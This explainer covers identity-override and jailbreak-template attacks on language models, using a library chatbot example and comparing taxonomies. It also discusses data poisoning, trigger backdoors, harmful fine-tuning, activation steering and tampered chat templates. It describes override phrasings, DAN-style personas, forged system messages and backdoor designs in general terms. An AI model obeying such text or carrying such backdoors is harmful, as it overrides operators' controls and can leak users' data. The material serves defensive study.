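# Identity override and jailbreak template injection: attacks on language models through the text they read

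## How does a chat model know who is speaking and who it is meant to be?

Identity override and jailbreak template injection are two kinds of attack on large language models, the AI systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An identity override is text that assigns the model a new identity, mode or role to displace the one its makers gave it and the limits that go with it. Jailbreak template injection places a request inside a reusable text written to make the model comply with whatever request it contains. Neither attack changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Both use the language interface, the text channel that carries everything a model acts on: instructions, messages, documents and the results of tools such as a web search.

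A chat model has only the text, including a few markers inserted by software, to indicate who is speaking. A person taking instructions at work can usually also rely on cues such as a face, a voice or a phone number.

### From a conversation to one sequence of tokens

Suppose a public library puts a help bot on its website. The library is the operator, because it builds a service on a model that another company, the developer, trained. Someone on the library's staff writes a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before every conversation. The instructions are that the model is the library's assistant and should answer questions about the library's services. The prompt also lists the opening hours as nine to six on weekdays and ten to four on Saturdays. A visitor then asks the bot when the library closes on Saturday.

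The software stores this exchange as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. But according to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, every model of this type only continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. The software therefore needs a chat template, a fixed format for turning the list of messages into one sequence that marks who is speaking.

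For the library, the sequence starts with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the library's instructions and a closing marker. Next are a marker for the user, the visitor's question and another closing marker. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, one token at a time, and answers as the assistant that the library closes at four, because such an answer is a plausible continuation. The model then produces a token that signals the end of the turn, and the software stops it. If the visitor asks something else, the software sends the whole sequence again with the answer and the new question added.

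Hugging Face warns that without the last of these role markers, the model may continue writing the visitor's message instead of replying to it. The markers also vary between models. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either one performs drastically worse with the wrong set.

OpenAI's documentation for its downloadable gpt-oss models describes one such format in more detail. Every message begins with a start marker and a header that names the role. Another marker separates the header from the content, and an end marker closes the message. The system message includes a sentence stating that the model is ChatGPT and that OpenAI trained it. An operator who wants a different identity writes it into a second message, the developer message, which in this format holds what most people call the system prompt. How the help bot identifies itself therefore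 depends partly on a sentence in the same stream of text as the question about Saturday.

### Real markers and lookalikes

In gpt-oss, as in many current models, the markers are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure and that ordinary writing should never produce. OpenAI lists seven, each with its own ID number.

A visitor can type into the chat box the same characters that a manual uses to print one of these markers, and on a screen the two look identical. Carefully built software encodes the visitor's message as plain text, so the characters become several ordinary tokens whose ID numbers differ from the marker's. This is roughly like typing the word "Enter" instead of pressing the Enter key. Careless software may run the finished text, including the visitor's message, through a converter that recognizes marker strings anywhere. This fixable bug turns the typed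 characters into a real marker.

A forged role marker is attacker text that imitates a role marker or an earlier turn of the conversation. It can consist entirely of ordinary text, with no reserved tokens, which makes it harder to deal with. Whether it works then depends on how the model responds to the resemblance. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) presents evidence that models rely more on a text's style than on its tags.

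A model also has no independent record of what it said earlier. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, notes that operators may send any sequence of messages they like, including "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote. The model cannot tell whether text under the user role comes from a separate visitor or from the operator's own program.

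### Whose instructions count

Role markers indicate how much authority a piece of text has, as well as who is speaking. According to Ye and colleagues, user text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response; assistant text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue; and tool text comes from outside, and the model should use it but never obey it.

The *Model Spec* turns this into an explicit order of authority. Its term "developer" can be misleading, because OpenAI uses it for the customer who builds on its models, which in the example is the library.

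| Level in the *Model Spec* | Where the text comes from | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override | No copying out of whole copyrighted books |
| System | Further rules that only OpenAI can set | Extra protections for a young visitor |
| Developer | The operator | The instruction to stick to library services |
| User | The person in the chat | The question about Saturday |
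| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can displace | A polite tone, without swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, attached files, the assistant's earlier messages | A catalogue record, or an email that the visitor quotes |

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, or the later one if their authority is equal. It should treat text in the bottom row as information unless someone higher up gives that text authority. For example, a programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's README file.

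In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an operator tells the assistant that it may output any book at full length, and a user asks for one. OpenAI wants the model to decline and offer a summary, because the rule protecting authors' rights sits at root level and the operator cannot waive it. A system message that announces a special testing mode without safety rules does not lift root rules either. The model should also ignore attempts from lower levels to reinterpret higher-level rules or to talk it into playing a different persona. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe no changes to the order of authority.

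Other developers rank sources of instructions in similar ways. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses the term "principals" for itself, operators and users. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) condense several companies' documents into one ranking, from the developer's hard rules at the top down to web pages and tool results, which have no authority. They caution that this ranking is not a standard, and companies do rank the assistant's earlier turns differently. Even OpenAI's own documents differ, since the gpt-oss format places assistant text above tool text while the *Model Spec* puts both at the bottom.

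Unlike an office computer, which checks an account's permissions before opening a file, a chat model has no separate step that looks up the rank of a sentence and blocks it. The model has to infer rank from the markers and the wording as it predicts the next token, and instructions and data look alike. The library's opening hours and its instruction to stay on topic are neighboring sentences in one message. An email that the visitor pastes in may contain requests to a third person, and nothing in their grammar distinguishes them from requests to the bot.

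Operators can help by putting outside text in labeled blocks or a structured format such as JSON. OpenAI concedes that without this formatting, it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell injected instructions from the operator's own. But the formatting is itself text that the model has to interpret, and users mostly don't add it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them to a stranger. Because that line is in the user's own message, a model that read the message mechanically would treat it as the user's request. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. Developers train models to make such judgments, with varying success.

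### Where the persona and the refusals come from

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text from a huge collection. It will continue a poem as readily as a recipe or an argument on a forum. Given the visitor's question about Saturday, it might answer, or it might add three more questions like those on a library's website.

The developer then trains the base model further on conversations in the chat template. The assistant in those conversations is a fairly consistent character, helpful, polite and unwilling to do certain things, and the model learns to continue the assistant's turn in that character. This default character is the Assistant persona. OpenAI says its own models can continue any input but are designed to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

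The traits of this character seem to be connected. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, says that training even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might also learn that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person it is talking to. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, not a measured result, but it is part of why the company prefers explained values to long lists of rules.

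The same process teaches the model to refuse. In the simplest version, people compare and score the model's answers to many requests. They give a refusal a high score if the request was for bomb-making instructions and a low score if it was for opening hours. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more probable. Anthropic has the model do part of the scoring. In its method, Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles during training (Fortune, 2026). The 2023 principles were a list drawn from sources including the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic replaced the list with a much more detailed document in January 2026. In an early account of the method, Anthropic said the model responded more appropriately to hostile inputs even though it had received no human data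 on harmlessness.

Either way, the result is a tendency in the weights. The model is also trained to be helpful, and which tendency prevails depends on how the request reads. OpenAI says its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. It openly accepts that a thief can pose as a shopkeeper, and calls this human misuse rather than AI misbehavior because, it argues, withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical.

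Other gaps are less deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models do not yet behave as the Spec prescribes. Training lags behind the written rules, sometimes teaches the opposite of what the company intended, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly when circumstances change. The last two problems matter most for attacks through text, because an attacker can search for situations that training missed.

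### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an operator or a user. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in outside content that the model reads on someone's behalf.

Damianakis and Psounis state the second definition formally. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (documents, web pages, tool results). The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content. The attacker looks for a text x that, placed in u (a direct attack) or in some part of d (an indirect attack), maximizes the probability of a response that meets the attacker's goal. The definition uses probability because a model can answer the same input differently between runs.

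Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a visitor gets the library's help bot to ignore its instructions and write advertising copy for a bakery. This is a direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the library's rule. The same model would write the copy for anyone whose system prompt allowed it. If the library's catalogue takes in records from outside publishers, and one of them contains a line telling language models to send readers to a particular bookshop, the injection is indirect and the visitor is one of its victims.

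A jailbreak is not always an injection. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of the "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks the model to speak as a grandmother, sent to a model with no system prompt. The role-play targets the model's refusals, but there are no instructions from an operator or another user to override. An attack is both a jailbreak and an injection when a visitor gets the library's bot to drop its instructions and explain how to build a weapon, which breaks both the operator's rule and the developer's. In the order of authority, a jailbreak targets the top level and an injection targets the levels below it.

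Researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in different ways, which affects what their statistics cover. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a role with higher privilege. Damianakis and Psounis exclude plain collections of harmful requests from their corpus of 444,498 attack instructions because such requests have no instructions to override. Figures from that corpus are therefore poor evidence of how often models refuse.

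## What are identity override and jailbreak template injection?

"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" classify an attack by whose rules it breaks, while "identity override" and "jailbreak template injection" describe how the attacker built the text, so one message can fit all four labels. The last two are not standard terms. Researchers and security organizations classify the same texts as persona switching, role hijacking, scenario framing, instruction override, template attacks or structural spoofing, and their categories only partly overlap.

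### A new identity for the model

In an identity override, the attacker can present the new identity as a game or as a fact. Damianakis and Psounis list six forms of identity in PIAtlas, the taxonomy from their survey: an AI without rules, a special operating mode (such as for debugging or emergencies), a villain, a self split into a cautious half and an unfiltered half, a set of traits such as fearlessness, and an ordinary job. The job looks harmless, but if an email assistant accepts that it is now a mail-forwarding agent, sending someone's notes to a stranger becomes part of its work.

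An identity override usually has to be combined with a separate request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the individual techniques in a jailbreak "primitives" and calls those that support the attack without containing the request "augmentations". Its examples of augmentations include setting up a persona and planting invented exchanges in which the model has already complied.

People attacking a model often ask it to take on a new identity. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students in Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and produced 1,364 conversations. Role play was the most common technique in attacks that combined several. It occurred 331 times, and 240 of those attacks asked the model to be some other AI. Conversations that used impersonation or fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time,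 compared with 6.4% for requests that used no technique. This gap is weak evidence that the new identity made the difference, because the students chose their own methods and mostly mixed several. One small model is also a poor guide to larger current ones.

### Three meanings of "template"

In jailbreak template injection, the template is a wrapper of fixed text with a slot for a request. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, also separate the malicious question from a generic structure that manipulates the model, such as a role-play, a staged scenario or a passage to continue. The model reads the wrapper with the request inserted, and the attacker can change the request without changing the wrapper.

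This makes wrappers easy to pass on, because someone who couldn't write one can still copy it and fill in the slot. According to MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, people often publish jailbreak prompts that are known to work. Researchers can also study wrappers separately from requests. Damianakis and Psounis removed the requests where the text allowed it. One benchmark in their collection pairs the same 400 tool names with several wrappers.

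"Injection" has a broader meaning here than in "prompt injection". It means placing the wrapper in text the model reads, either by pasting it into the chat or by hiding it in a document. A wrapper pasted into a chat with no system prompt therefore counts, even though it, like the "grandma" exploit, is not a prompt injection.

"Template" can also refer to the chat template, which an attacker can imitate by putting forged role markers in an ordinary message. Many wrappers contain forged markers, but a wrapper doesn't need them, and an attacker can also use them in a one-off message.

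Finally, an attacker can edit the chat template itself, which comes as a file with many downloadable models. This changes how the software assembles every conversation, so the attacker doesn't need to send a message. This attack is a borderline case because it leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the software around the model.

### Six parts of an attack text

PIAtlas offers the most precise vocabulary for what goes into a wrapper. Damianakis and Psounis derived its taxonomy by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text could change. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text,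 and the taxonomy has one class for each part.

In their running example, an email assistant reads a planted command to send meeting notes to an outside address. The last column describes how each class alters that command.

| Class | Part of the text that changes | The command to send the notes, altered in that part |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to ignore all earlier instructions comes first |
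| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A label presents the command as a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | The command is in code, with a request to decode it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The writer claims to be the system administrator |
| Scenario framing | The situation, including the model's role | The text tells the model that it is an AI without rules |
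| Output coercion | The form of the response | The text dictates how the reply must begin |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques. Identity override corresponds to the persona technique in the scenario framing class. Other techniques in that class cover simulated computer systems, fiction and games. Forged role markers belong to structural spoofing.

Jailbreak templates have no class of their own because the classes apply to the shortest stretch of words that changes one part, and a template is a whole text made of such stretches. The median template in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labeled contains three techniques from two classes.

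The paper presents the six decisions as a simplified account of a model's behavior, not its architecture, and the number six as provisional. To test that number, it compares the classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route. None required a seventh class. This is reasonable support for six classes, although the people who designed them also decided which categories fitted.

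### Telling neighbors apart

The most useful test for identity override is whose identity the text changes. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, while a person claiming to be someone is social engineering. The two can sound alike because a message about a "system administrator" might assign that role to the model or claim it for the writer. But they need different defenses. The library could expose a false head librarian by checking for a staff login, but that check wouldn't stop text that tells the bot it is a different AI.

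Claims of authority can also be classified by whether they appear in prose or in the formatting. A visitor who writes that she is an administrator is using social engineering, but if she puts the claim in a line made to look like a system message, she is using structural spoofing, though the wording may be almost identical. Structural spoofing imitates the markers that the model was trained to trust, so a defense can target it by separating real markers from ordinary text.

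A few narrower rules settle cases close to identity override:

- Text that declares the model's rules void, without naming any new identity, mode or environment, is instruction manipulation. Naming a mode turns it into a persona.
- Praising the model's existing courage is flattery, a kind of social engineering. Telling the model that it is now fearless assigns a persona.
- Inventing something the assistant has already said is structural spoofing. Dictating what it must say next is output coercion.
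- A stated purpose in the real world, such as an audit, is social engineering. An invented world in which the request is normal is scenario framing.

One text can pass several tests. A persona announced in a fake system message counts as both scenario framing and structural spoofing.

These rules seem workable. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 used them to label 8,663 texts, and the first author labeled 300 of those without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the first author was the only checker and had helped write the rules, so it is still unknown whether outsiders would agree as well.

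The tests also depend on a clear description of the attack. A report on one hacking competition mentioned attackers "impersonating a character such as a professor". Damianakis and Psounis left two classifications open because it was unclear whether the attacker or the model was playing the professor.

### Where other catalogues put them

Someone who looks up these attacks in another catalogue will find them under different headings, and sometimes under none.

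| What the text contains | MITRE | Damianakis and Psounis | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new identity for the model | Roleplay / persona switching | Scenario framing | Impersonation |
| A new mode for the model | Roleplay / persona switching | Scenario framing | Privilege escalation |
| A person's claim to be an administrator | No strategy of its own | Social engineering | Privilege escalation |
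| An order to ignore earlier instructions | Instruction override | Instruction manipulation | Goal conflict |
| Invented earlier turns | No strategy of its own | Structural spoofing | Goal conflict or data poisoning |
| A reusable wrapper | No strategy of its own | Sorted by its contents | Sorted by its contents |

MITRE's ATLAS entry on jailbreaks comes closest to describing identity override as a single idea. The entry lists nine common strategies, including persona switching, which covers any instruction to adopt "an identity or mode that allows unrestricted answers". It also counts changes to a model's weights as jailbreaks, so if an incident report cites only the ATLAS code for a jailbreak, readers can't tell whether the attacker typed a message or altered the model.

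Giarrusso and colleagues sort attacks into seven families: impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Identity override falls under the first two. Telling the model to play an unfiltered AI is impersonation, while telling it that it runs in developer mode or that someone has already freed it from its constraints is privilege escalation. In the Rome experiment, impersonation appeared in 696 conversations and privilege escalation in 100. Both counts include more than identity overrides, because impersonation also covers fiction and harmless-looking pretexts, and privilege escalation also covers text in capital letters.

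Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) use the label "role hijacking" in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, which covers chatbots that look up documents before answering. Their definition includes attackers who reassign the model's persona and attackers who grant themselves higher privileges, which are separate classes in PIAtlas. They also list role hijacking only as a direct attack, typed by the user. Damianakis and Psounis classify placement separately, so an attack that assigns a new identity stays in the same class if it arrives in a web page. That seems the better choice, since the words are the same in both places.

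Researchers can classify even a famous template in different ways. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a widely copied family of prompts that give the model an alter ego without rules. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as fictional framing combined with goal conflict. Damianakis and Psounis classified the "DAN-style composites" in another organization's list as a persona combined with an instruction override.

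Classification schemes neglect forged role markers the most. Of the 29 earlier schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison, only 8 name structural spoofing as a category. The schemes from NIST (the US standards institute) and OWASP (a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks) do not. MITRE's does, but only through an entry for false documents planted in a database that a model searches, which is rather different from an imitated system message. The count depends on how strictly one reads each category. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, include text that the model mistakes for its own conversation history, but file it under goal conflict. Still, a security team that builds its tests from one of these lists could easily leave out forged markers, which appeared in about three quarters of the attacks sampled from one competition to attack a defended email assistant.

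A taxonomy of jailbreak techniques can help a detector somewhat. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations that contained successful jailbreaks. It recognized 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without their taxonomy and 78.0% with it. They did not test harmless conversations, so the gain might come with more false alarms. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques used, finding on average 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

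### Five texts that reach the library's bot

Suppose five different texts reach the library's help bot during one week.

A student tells the library's chatbot that it is no longer the library's assistant but an AI with no rules, then asks it to write his history essay. This is an identity override, which PIAtlas calls scenario framing. He made the prompt up on the spot, so it is hardly a template yet, but it becomes one if his classmates copy it and swap in their own essay questions.

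A woman tells the bot that she is the head librarian and asks for the names of everyone with overdue books. This is social engineering, not identity override or jailbreak template injection, because her claim is about herself and doesn't try to change the bot's role. The bot should still refuse her request.

Another visitor wants the same list. He writes that the head librarian has approved the request, and formats that line to look like a message from the library's own system. The false authority now comes from the format, which makes this a forged role marker and structural spoofing. The bot is still the library's assistant, so there is no identity override.

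Someone else pastes in a template from a forum. It forbids refusals, dictates how the answer must begin, and leaves a blank for a request. The user has filled the blank by asking for help making a weapon. This is jailbreak template injection, although the template doesn't give the model a new identity. It works through output coercion, and any other request could go in the blank.

The last text arrives in a catalogue record from an outside publisher. It starts with a fake system message in which the publisher claims that the bot has entered a maintenance mode where its usual rules do not apply. A command to send readers to a particular bookshop follows. The publisher has placed the same text in records for other libraries, changing only the command.

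This example combines both attacks. The announcement of a new mode is an identity override, the reusable text around the command is a jailbreak template, and the fake system message adds structural spoofing. The example is also an indirect injection. The bookshop command breaks only the library's rules, but the publisher could replace that command with a request that the developer trained the model to refuse.

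### When a new role is not an attack

The PIAtlas tests are meant for text already taken to be an attack. They are deliberately based on wording rather than intent, so they cannot distinguish an attack from an innocent request with the same form. For example, the library's own system prompt tells the model that it is the library's assistant, which counts as a job persona if only the wording is considered.

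An identity override differs from an operator's persona in who assigns the role and which limits the role is supposed to remove. Ahmed and colleagues describe the system prompt as the place where the operator sets a chatbot's persona, permissions and policy. The library therefore has the authority to make its bot a talking owl on its children's page, and the bot still refuses whatever the model refused before.

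Users can also assign roles, within the limits set for them. A visitor might ask the bot to play an interviewer so that she can practice for a job at the library, which is fine if the operator allows such conversations. A request for a story about a poisoner is also ordinary fiction, and the model can write the character without giving a usable recipe. The request becomes an attack when the story is a way to get content that the model would otherwise withhold. MITRE lists this strategy separately from persona switching.

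An operator's persona can also be an attack. Anyone who pays for direct access to a model can write the system prompt, and *AI Security Leaderboard* lists personas placed there among the techniques attackers add to a request. The talking owl changes the bot's manner, but a system prompt that tells the model it is an AI exempt from its developer's rules is an identity override, even when it comes from the operator, because it is an attempt to remove limits the operator has no authority to lift.

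## How do they differ from attacks on the model itself?

None of the five texts that reached the library's bot changed the model. Once the conversation ends, or the library deletes the publisher's catalogue records, the bot behaves as it did before. A model-level attack changes the weights, the training data or the internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model produces an answer). Its effects can last after every hostile message is gone.

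Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, distinguish attacks through text from attacks on the model by phase. They class prompt injection and jailbreaks as transient attacks on inference, when a finished model answers requests, and data poisoning and backdoors as persistent attacks on learning. Most attacks fit this division, but some hostile texts persist after the conversation ends, and some attackers who deliver only text first need access to the model's weights.

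### Four kinds of model-level attack

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters material that a model will learn from. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term when the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training. If the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model, they call it model poisoning.

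The access an attacker needs depends on which stage of training they target. As *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, anyone who can put text on the web can try to poison pretraining, the first stage. Poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack on a model's training data depended on the number of bad documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain string. A hundred documents had no effect, but 250 were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training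 text.

The researchers chose gibberish, a modest goal, because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether more complicated behavior would take more documents. They also did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors* cites their work as evidence that it does.

The gibberish is an example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers can create a backdoor through poisoned data, fine-tuning or direct changes to the weights, and the trigger can be ordinary. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a downloadable agent, a model that acts through tools, on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date in its system message and an extra tool call that sent data to an outsider. The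 fine-tuned agent gives the user the same reply whether or not the trigger is present.

Harmful fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples that teach it to misbehave. An attacker can do this to a downloaded model or through a fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues did both, using a Llama model and OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. They taught the models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

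Fine-tuning can also do damage without a trigger. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a malicious character's answers to everyday questions, such as questions about health. Some of the malice carried over to other subjects. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a buyer who tested only their abilities would not have noticed the change in behavior.

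Edits to internal activations leave the weight file alone. Whoever controls the software that runs the model adds something to the numbers in one or more layers, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts this and fine-tuning into one formula. If a layer receives the numbers *h*, multiplies them by weights *W* and adds a fixed offset *b*, then the change to its output is

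Δ*h* = *m*₁Δ*W* *h* + *m*₂Δ*b*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ set the strength of each change. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both *W* and *b*. Activation steering, the usual form of such edits, changes only *b*, and it stops when someone removes the code that does it.

### The attacks compared

| | Identity override or jailbreak template | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Harmful fine-tuning | Edited activations |
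|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must have access to | A chat box, or a document the model will read | Text that the developer will collect for training | Training data, the training process or the weights | Downloadable weights, a fine-tuning service or its data | The software that runs the model |
| What changes | The text in front of the model | The training data, and through it the weights | The weights, in a way that stays hidden without the trigger | The weights | The numbers inside the model during an answer |
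| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation, or as long as the document stays in use | As long as the model, though later training may weaken it | The same, and sometimes through safety training | As long as anyone uses the altered copy | As long as the altered software runs |
| Who is affected | The people in that conversation, or everyone whose assistant reads the document | Everyone who uses the model or a model built on it | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Users of the altered copy | Users of that service |
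| What traces remain | The text, if the operator keeps logs | The planted documents, and perhaps poor results in safety tests | Few, unless a tester finds the trigger | Weights that differ from the original | The added code |
| How to repair it | Delete the text and start again | Remove the documents and retrain | Install a clean copy, or try specialized removal | Return to the original weights | Remove the code |

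The entries on traces and repair are the least certain. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's billions of weights, the way an operator can find a suspicious message by reading a log. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) explains that widespread poisoning may show up in ordinary safety tests, because the model complies with requests it should refuse. A model with a backdoor can pass the same tests if none of them includes the trigger.

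Researchers have made some progress with tools that search for unknown triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Researchers have also tried to detect when a model starts to misbehave. In experiments on deliberately backdoored models, simple detectors that read the model's activations scored above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

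Different backdoors may also change a model's internals in similar ways. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports five internal features that shifted strongly in at least two of three kinds of backdoor. All the backdoors were in versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the pattern may not hold in other models.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning is not dependable, though a more targeted method removed backdoors better in the models tested. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack that alters a model's weights before release so that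 a backdoor emerges only after a user fine-tunes the model. Most operators would do better to install a clean copy, though one may not exist after a successful attack on pretraining.

### Why a defense against one misses the other

Suppose the library's bot runs on a downloaded model with a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, triggered by the date. Every visitor's message is harmless, so a filter that inspects messages finds nothing to block. The library cannot strip out the trigger without knowing what it is, and even a perfect filter would leave the backdoor in the model's weights.

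If the library replaces the model with a clean copy from the developer, the backdoor is gone. But the student can still tell the bot that it is an AI with no rules, and the publisher's catalogue records still contain their fake system message. A model whose weights no attacker has altered can still respond badly to hostile text because of how developers train personas and refusals.

The defenses against the two kinds of attack therefore have little in common. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) match defenses to what the attacker can access. Against someone who can only send prompts, they list refusal training, request limits, output filters and monitoring for abuse. Against someone who can influence training data, they list records of the data's origin, signed datasets and scans for poisoned data. Against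 someone who can fine-tune the model, they suggest repeating the safety tests after each change and accepting only signed updates. A message filter provides some of the first set of defenses but none of the others.

### Strings, saved notes and poisoned wrappers

Optimized strings are sequences of tokens, often meaningless to a person, that a search program finds by measuring how each change affects the model's answer. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The search requires the model's weights but does not change them, and the attacker sends the resulting string as an ordinary message.

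*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating the search for an attack string from the string itself. It defines inference-time attacks as ones that go through the model's input and need no access to weights or training. It treats GCG as a method for generating attacks, and classifies the resulting string by what it does when the model reads it. This seems right, since someone who copies the string from a website needs no access to the weights, just like someone who copies a jailbreak template. The scheme is not perfectly consistent, though, because it also includes attacks on the way a model picks its next token, some of which require access to the model's internals.

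Filters and refusal training are relevant defenses because the string is a hostile message. The choice to release a model's weights also matters because it affects how attackers can search for the string. Villa and colleagues note that attackers can inspect openly released models such as Llama, but can only send text to Claude and observe the output. Strings found on an open model sometimes work on others, so keeping the weights private is only partial protection.

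Saved text is a borderline case because it persists. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose a visitor gets the library's bot to save a note that it should recommend a particular bookshop. The software then inserts the note into later conversations, perhaps with other people, and starting a new conversation doesn't get rid of it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat stored memory as a route by which an injection can reach a model, alongside the user's message, outside content and tool output.

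This is an exception to Villa and colleagues' rule that prompt injection is transient, but the note still isn't an attack on the model itself, because the weights haven't changed. The library can repair the damage by deleting the note, if it can find it. Operators can limit the spread by keeping each user's memory separate and recording where every entry came from.

A text can also look like a jailbreak template when the fault is in the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor that is triggered when a request sits between two particular lines from a Shakespeare play. Similar requests in the style of an old-fashioned character don't trigger it. Someone reading the logs would probably mistake the text for a role-play wrapper and add it to a filter. Sending the same text to a copy of the model without the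 backdoor would help show where the fault is, because that copy should refuse.

### Tampered chat template files

A chat template is a small program. In GGUF, a common format for downloadable models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Developers usually publish full-size models, and other people convert them into the smaller GGUF files that many people run. An attacker can edit the template in one of these files and publish it under a plausible name.

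*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The chat template adds a hidden instruction to the system message when the user's text contains a chosen phrase. Across eighteen models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. Without it, the models behaved almost exactly as before.

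Fogel and colleagues compare the access that this attack requires with three alternatives:

| | Training-time poisoning | System prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Tampered chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs access to training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Needs control of the victim's deployment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Needs access while the model runs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the weights | Yes | No | No | No |
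| Survives a reload of the model | Yes | No | No | Yes |

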